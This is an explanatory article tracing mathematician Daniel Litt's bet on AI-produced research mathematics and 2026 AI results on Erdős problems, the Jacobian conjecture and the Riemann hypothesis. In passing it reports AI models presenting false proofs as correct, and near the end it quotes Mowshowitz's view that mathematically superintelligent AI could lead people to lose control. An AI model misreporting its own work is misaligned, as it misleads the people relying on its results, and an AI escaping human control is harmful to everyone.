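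In his section of the companion paper, Litt called it the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found "exciting in itself", rather than as a sign of things to come. He left judgments of its importance to people who knew the area better. OpenAI solicited the commentary, according to a Scientific American report quoted in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly*, so the company had some influence over who judged the result. The commentary still included criticism as well as praise. Melanie Matchett Wood, for example, criticised the model's paper for failing to cite closely related work.

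That report also quoted Litt as calling the disproof "the unique interesting result produced autonomously by AI so far". This seems hard to reconcile with his comment on Problem 1196, unless he did not count Price's result as autonomous. Price usually had a fresh copy of the chatbot check each attempt, and repeated the process until the proof looked right.

The disproof was a good test of whether Litt would raise his standards for AI after it succeeded, because there were plenty of reasons to play the result down. Bloom was less surprised once he learned that the model had found a counterexample, and less still when he saw that it generalised Erdős's grid. Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, at first thought the model had proved the conjecture, and was relieved to learn that it had not, because a proof would have seemed to need a major new idea. Even so, he wrote that he would have recommended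 the paper to the *Annals* without hesitation. Litt called the solution clever and natural, and did not discount it for being natural.

The problem was already well known. On 16 April, a month before the announcement, Bloom included it in a list of the top ten Erdős problems, partly to show that not all Erdős problems were trivial. Noga Alon wrote that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had probably thought about it.

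Attention still mattered, but the number of people who had tried the problem was a poor measure of it, because most of them believed Erdős and looked for a proof. To find a counterexample, a person would have had to spend a long time trying to disprove the conjecture, believe that other number fields were worth exploring, and know the right part of number theory. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build one from number fields, but he kept their degree bounded and made no progress. Wood thought that the assembled experts could have found a counterexample in about the time they spent studying the model's solution, but they had no reason to try.

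Litt concluded that mathematicians had probably missed some good mathematics because of specialisation. In January he had argued that well-known conjectures rarely turn out to have short proofs, which was mild evidence that mathematicians do not overlook many easy proofs. In May he still thought such proofs had been rare, but suspected that people were about to discover quite a few more.

Gowers proposed measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints an expert would need to reconstruct it, to make judgments about new ideas less subjective. If the hints take *k* yes-or-no choices to specify, someone without them could try all 2ᵏ combinations, so ten choices mean 1,024 attempts. An unexpected hint would have to count for more. He guessed that the unit distance disproof needed fairly few hints, such as "look for a counterexample", and that some of the best human proofs in the area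 needed many more.

Litt judged a new idea by whether people could build on it. The first evidence that they could build on this one came within weeks. Quanta Magazine reports that four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture, about sums and products.

### Long lists and single problems

Litt ended his section of the companion paper by writing that mathematicians choose a few questions out of curiosity and try to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous AI mathematics had come from "trawling through entire problem lists" and solving some of the problems. To judge such results, a reader needs to know how many problems the AI failed to solve. Litt had already complained in January that some companies were doing publicity rather than science.

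| Test | Problems tried | Newly solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, conference problems (as Litt recalled in January 2026) | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Google DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | 2 | 3% |

These rates are an imperfect measure of progress because they come from different lists of problems. DeepMind's second team tried only problems that someone had already written in formal logic, while Epoch AI chose problems whose solutions would be of mathematical interest. The lists also change over time. Once models have solved the easiest problems, the rest are harder on average, so a model that has not improved will score lower on them.

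A success rate of 2.5% would be poor for a person, who at a month per problem would spend 29 years trying all 353 and solve nine. An AI system can try them all at once, and DeepMind put its cost at a few hundred dollars per problem. If that means $300 for each problem tried, each solution cost about $12,000, including failures. This may be a good price for working through a list, but it is little help to a mathematician who wants one particular problem solved.

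Failed attempts do not make a correct proof less valuable, but they matter for predicting whether a model can produce another. Wood similarly pointed out that readers of the unit distance disproof learned nothing from it about all the times AI had wrongly claimed to have a proof.

Trawling also requires a list of problems. Erdős left a long one, but Litt wrote that many algebraic geometers work on research programmes rather than separate problems, and that their best-known questions usually seem to need new theory. AI had so far had minimal impact in that field, though he did not expect that to last long.

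## Why did Litt concede early, and what does he still doubt?

In July 2025, four months after the bet, internal models at OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. In a post quoted by the software blogger Willison (2025), Litt called such a result immensely impressive, but said it was "obviously not" clear that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was on the horizon. He pointed out that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He thought models still had trouble with long contexts, long-term planning and consistency, though he allowed that some of these problems might be solved soon or already have been.

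In January 2026 Litt put Besiroglu's chance of winning at 25% or a little more. AI then solved more problems than he had expected in the first round of First Proof. In February he wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet", which implies a chance above 50%.

In January, Litt had told Epoch AI that an interesting new definition, a good question, a conjecture, a new technique or the beginnings of a theory would be a sign that high-quality research was coming. First Proof called only for proofs of statements that mathematicians had already chosen, so it could show few of these signs. Litt nearly doubled his forecast, or more than doubled it, without waiting for them.

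### The obstacles he weighed in February

Litt considered five obstacles in February: models passed off false proofs as true, lacked creativity, could not sustain long tasks, could not learn new mathematical objects, and might cost too much. He concluded that AI would probably overcome them. In his January interview, he had described most of these weaknesses in ways that made them look temporary, which helps explain his conclusion.

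He expected software that translates ordinary proofs into Lean to improve dramatically within a few years, and gave this as one reason for not working on such translations himself. A proof checker can reject a false proof before anyone wastes time reading it, but it does not make a model less likely to present a false proof as correct.

Litt saw creativity as a continuum from applying a known technique to inventing a new one, since a new technique is arguably a hundred old things put together. He had rarely solved a problem with a brilliant idea without first working on it for months. He took up one problem in 2016 and solved it in 2024, using an ingredient that did not exist until 2023. If time is a large part of creativity, a model that can work for months may become more creative, though Litt was not sure that creativity requires only time.

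On long tasks, he said that once models could do six months of software engineering, he would not be surprised if they also did good mathematics. He was more worried about new objects, because training a new model for each subject would be expensive, but the bet did not count training costs.

If the five obstacles were independent and AI had to overcome all of them, Litt would have expected to lose the bet only if he gave AI at least about an 87% chance of overcoming each one, since 0.87⁵ is about 0.5. But a better model would probably make progress on several at once, so the obstacles are not independent. And by August, Litt had decided that AI did not need to overcome all of them.

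### July and August 2026

On 20 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the company's model Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture says that if a polynomial map passes a simple test based on its derivatives, another polynomial map can undo it. Litt posted at two in the morning that he could not stop laughing, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*. The article also quotes the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, who cautioned that the result did not come from a one-line prompt.

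Twelve days later, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to long-standing problems, or substantial progress on them, by an internal version of the model the company later released as GPT-6 Astra. Litt called the results "a big deal" and conceded within days. Mowshowitz reproduces his announcement in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a post in a newsletter about AI. Litt wrote that the bet had not strictly resolved, because he thought AI had yet to produce a number theory paper of *Annals* quality. But he said he had clearly been wrong about the capabilities needed to write one, and that such a paper was "just a matter of time".

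| Term of the bet | The ten results | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Number theory | Geometry, codes, groups, complexity, graph theory | No |
| *Annals* quality | Long-standing problems, but weak writing | Probably, for some |
| Autonomy | The model found the arguments; people helped with the manuscripts | Mostly |
| Repeatability | Ten results at once | Yes, outside number theory |
| At most $100,000 per paper | About $2,000 of tokens, without failed attempts | Probably |

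Two of the results concern lattices, regular grids of points that number theorists also study, but none is number theory in the ordinary sense.

The quality of the papers is harder to judge than the quality of the theorems. Henry Yuen, who had spent years on one of the ten problems, was in awe of the result but disappointed by the manuscript. Like many of the First Proof solutions, it explained routine steps at length and the crucial one too briefly. People had prepared that manuscript with the model's help, so its defects do not show exactly what the model would have written alone. OpenAI says its system generated all the mathematical arguments. Willison (2026) wanted to see the prompts, which would show how much guidance the model received.

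OpenAI says finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000, which Willison takes to be the cost of each problem and Mowshowitz the cost of all ten. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company had also tried other major problems without success, but did not say how many. The bet allowed $100,000 per paper, or $1 million for ten. Even if the cost of failed attempts counts toward that limit, OpenAI could have failed on 490 other problems at $2,000 per attempt, or on 4,990 at $200 per attempt, which is the average if Mowshowitz is right.

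Alpöge gave the same ten problems to Claude Fable, which solved five within a day. He said he had used a generic prompt, given the model no internet access and taken care that no information leaked. Fable found essentially the same argument as OpenAI's model on only one of the five, a question about the volume of convex shapes. The ability was therefore not limited to one unreleased system. But Alpöge had an advantage over OpenAI because he already knew a model could solve these problems. Mowshowitz argued that choosing the right problem is often most of the difficulty, and that OpenAI should have tried its older model on them for comparison.

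Conceding early cost Litt little on average. He gave up his remaining chance of winning $250 instead of losing $750, which was worth $50 if AI had a 95% chance of meeting the terms by March 2030, or $10 if it had a 99% chance.

Besiroglu had not expected to win so soon either. In March 2025 he wrote that the bet was mostly symbolic and that his median estimate for the achievement was "maybe just after 2030", which put his chance of winning slightly below one half. Greg Burnham recalled in the Epoch AI interview that Besiroglu had moved towards Litt's view by January 2026. No public reply from Besiroglu to the concession has been found.

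### Litt's explanation of his mistake

Litt told Be Giant that he had been wrong about two things. Models had acquired some of their missing abilities more easily than he expected, and they had turned out not to need others. He had reasoned that since the models knew so much but were still not doing very good mathematics, they must be missing something. In August he still thought that they lacked many human skills, but that their superhuman strengths could make up for this.

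Yuen's problem illustrates both errors. It concerns games in which two players share quantum entanglement but cannot communicate. If they cannot win one game with certainty, their chance of winning many games at once should shrink as the number of games grows, and the question is how fast. In 2016 Yuen proved that this chance shrinks at least polynomially, for example like 1/*n*, which is 1% for 100 games. OpenAI's model proved that it shrinks exponentially, for example like 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.003% for 100 games.

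About a month before the announcement, Yuen tried GPT-5.5 on the problem and it made little progress, so the ability to solve it seems to have arrived quickly. The new proof starts where Yuen's paper stopped and adds techniques that Yuen suspected specialists in two other fields already knew between them. A person would probably have had to learn those fields or happen to meet the right specialist. Yuen still could not see why anyone would have thought of the approach, so familiarity with those fields may not fully explain how the model found it.

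### The Riemann hypothesis

Litt's January forecasts about the most famous problems failed faster than his bet did. Epoch AI had asked him about the seven Millennium Prize problems, six of which were still open. Each carries a $1 million prize.

| Litt's forecast for the next ten years | By late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI solves no Millennium problem autonomously | AI had a large part in solving two, with human help on at least one |
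| Nobody solves more than about one | Two solved |
| 15% chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Proved |

The Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, was the first to be solved, by OpenAI in September. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede mention a heated dispute over how much of that work was due to people and how much to AI.

The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. These zeros determine how far the primes deviate from their expected frequency. Mathematicians had long known that the zeros lie less than half a unit from the line, but could not rule out zeros arbitrarily close to that limit.

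On 10 August, days after the concession, Anthropic announced that a research version of Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had found something else while trying. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* describes this as AI's first major advance on the distribution of primes. Claude volunteered to write the paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it, so the result was closer to the bet's terms than any of OpenAI's ten, although Litt no longer had to rule on it. Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Number theory* lists a 19 October article on an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that keeps the zeros a fixed distance from the old limit. Human experts had worked through that proof, and one called its implications "staggering". Aaronson (2026) noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved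 the Riemann Hypothesis* that by November AI had shown that no zero is more than 3/8 of a unit from the critical line.

On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis, written with Claude in 17.4 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof checkers.

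Litt had been right about the likely form of a proof. Mathematicians had proved a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite fields (number systems with finitely many elements), and he expected someone to find substitutes for the steps that make no sense for whole numbers. Alpöge describes a similar approach in the letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The new argument is based on Sergei Stepanov's proof for finite fields. Stepanov counted how many times certain functions vanish at a point, a step with no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude imitated this step with a long chain of operations from another part of number theory.

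His timing was much further off. If a 15% chance over ten years is spread evenly, the chance of a proof in the first ten months is about 1.3%. Others were just as surprised. Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and a week before the announcement forecasters still expected one around 2035.

The proof probably does not satisfy the exception Litt made, in his comments on Besiroglu's market, for an AI that proved the hypothesis autonomously. Alpöge writes that he had Claude combining two ideas from a simplified setting and guided the work to the right analogous situation, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. Choosing that direction is detailed mathematical guidance that few people could have given. By his account, though, Claude did most of the later invention, and Litt had promised to favour Besiroglu in unclear cases. Litt would have had a difficult decision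 if the bet had still been open. No comment from Litt on the proof has been found.

### What he still doubted

In August Litt told Be Giant that the models' high-quality work covered "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do". The summary of *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), his conversation with the investor Lisha Li, lists intuition, theory-building and finding the right questions as remaining weaknesses. People at OpenAI agreed with part of this. Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, quotes Brown as saying that Astra was not building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting new conjectures.

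Mowshowitz accepted that the ten results had much in common, since each solved a precisely stated problem in a way that a computer could check, but he expected other kinds of results to follow soon. Litt did not rule this out, and told Be Giant that models might be able to produce any *Annals* paper by the following year.

The Riemann proof may already have weakened the doubt about theory-building, because mathematicians had expected a proof to require new theory or a surprising connection between fields. Alpöge says the proof draws on an astounding amount of mathematics. But he released Lean code instead of a conventional paper, and Williams reports that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

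Litt's more lasting doubt is whether people will understand what AI proves. He had told Epoch AI in January that he saw his job as understanding things and theorems as a test of whether he had succeeded. "AI can't understand something for me," he said. Even a model better than him in every respect might help only a little, because people develop intuition by working with mathematical objects themselves.

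He developed this worry in *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026), the published version of a talk he gave at an OpenAI meeting on the future of mathematics. The participants assumed that AI would become robustly superhuman at mathematics, and Litt told a story in which progress stalls anyway. He said it was "not a prediction" and that he expected mathematicians to adapt.

The story begins with things Litt had already seen in 2026. The number of papers was rising sharply while activity on MathOverflow, a website where mathematicians answer one another's questions, was falling. Different groups were using AI to solve the same problems. Three groups had proved a conjecture by Uriel Feige almost simultaneously, and at least two of them had found the proof with AI.

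In the 2027 Litt describes, universities still reward people for papers and solved conjectures, so the best career strategy is to have models pick conjectures and try to settle them, like playing a slot machine. Few people read the results, even among those who post them. Mathematicians also stop discussing unfinished work, because a model can complete a paper from a few key ideas. Several colleagues had told Litt that they were already keeping quiet for this reason.

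In the story, the situation improves somewhat in 2028, when cheap translation into Lean exposes and repairs many errors in the literature. But the Lean version of a proof can differ from the English one without readers noticing, so mathematicians can trust old statements more than the ideas behind them. From 2029, models also build theories and make conjectures, and people mostly direct computing power towards questions they like. Litt asks who will then engage with the work and how the profession will train its next generation.

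The causes are therefore institutional. Litt assumes that his technical doubts about AI will be resolved, but he still sees mathematics suffering because universities reward output that is no longer evidence of learning.

A month later he answered his own story in *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026). He again assumed that superhuman AI would arrive soon, but said his proposals required only that people could produce mathematical text without understanding it. He argued that proving theorems had never been the real goal, since a computer could list every consequence of the standard axioms and nobody would call that good mathematics. He proposed instead that the goals should be to produce and understand high-quality mathematics, and to train high-quality mathematicians.

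Litt expects more mathematics to create more work for mathematicians, because even if a computer could pick interesting questions and explain its answers beautifully, people would still have to learn from the explanations. He wants to preserve learning seminars, chance conversations and students knocking on a professor's door. He advised against reorganising the profession around theory-building, asking questions and exposition, where AI was arguably still weaker, because models improve much faster than universities change.

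This argument depends on someone being willing to pay for human understanding, and in January Litt had called it an open question whether anyone would. De Toffoli and Duede go further, saying that an argument nobody can follow should not count as a proof. Litt treats AI's results as real mathematics that people have yet to absorb.

Mowshowitz objected that Litt was worrying about the wrong danger. Litt had written on X that his nightmare was a profession that kept playing the slot machine, failed to train its successors and died because nobody cared enough to continue. Mowshowitz replied that if people kept control of the world's resources, they would have plenty of time and money for mathematics, and those who loved it would keep studying it. But he expected AI that was superintelligent at mathematics to become superintelligent at everything else soon afterwards. People might then lose control,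 and if they did, they probably would not survive for long.

His objection holds only if skill at mathematics carries over to most other things, or helps AI improve itself until it does. Williams thinks either is possible, but that models might also solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Litt had told Epoch AI that he was generally sceptical about AI accelerating its own progress, in the same interview in which he gave the Riemann hypothesis a 15% chance of being solved within ten years.
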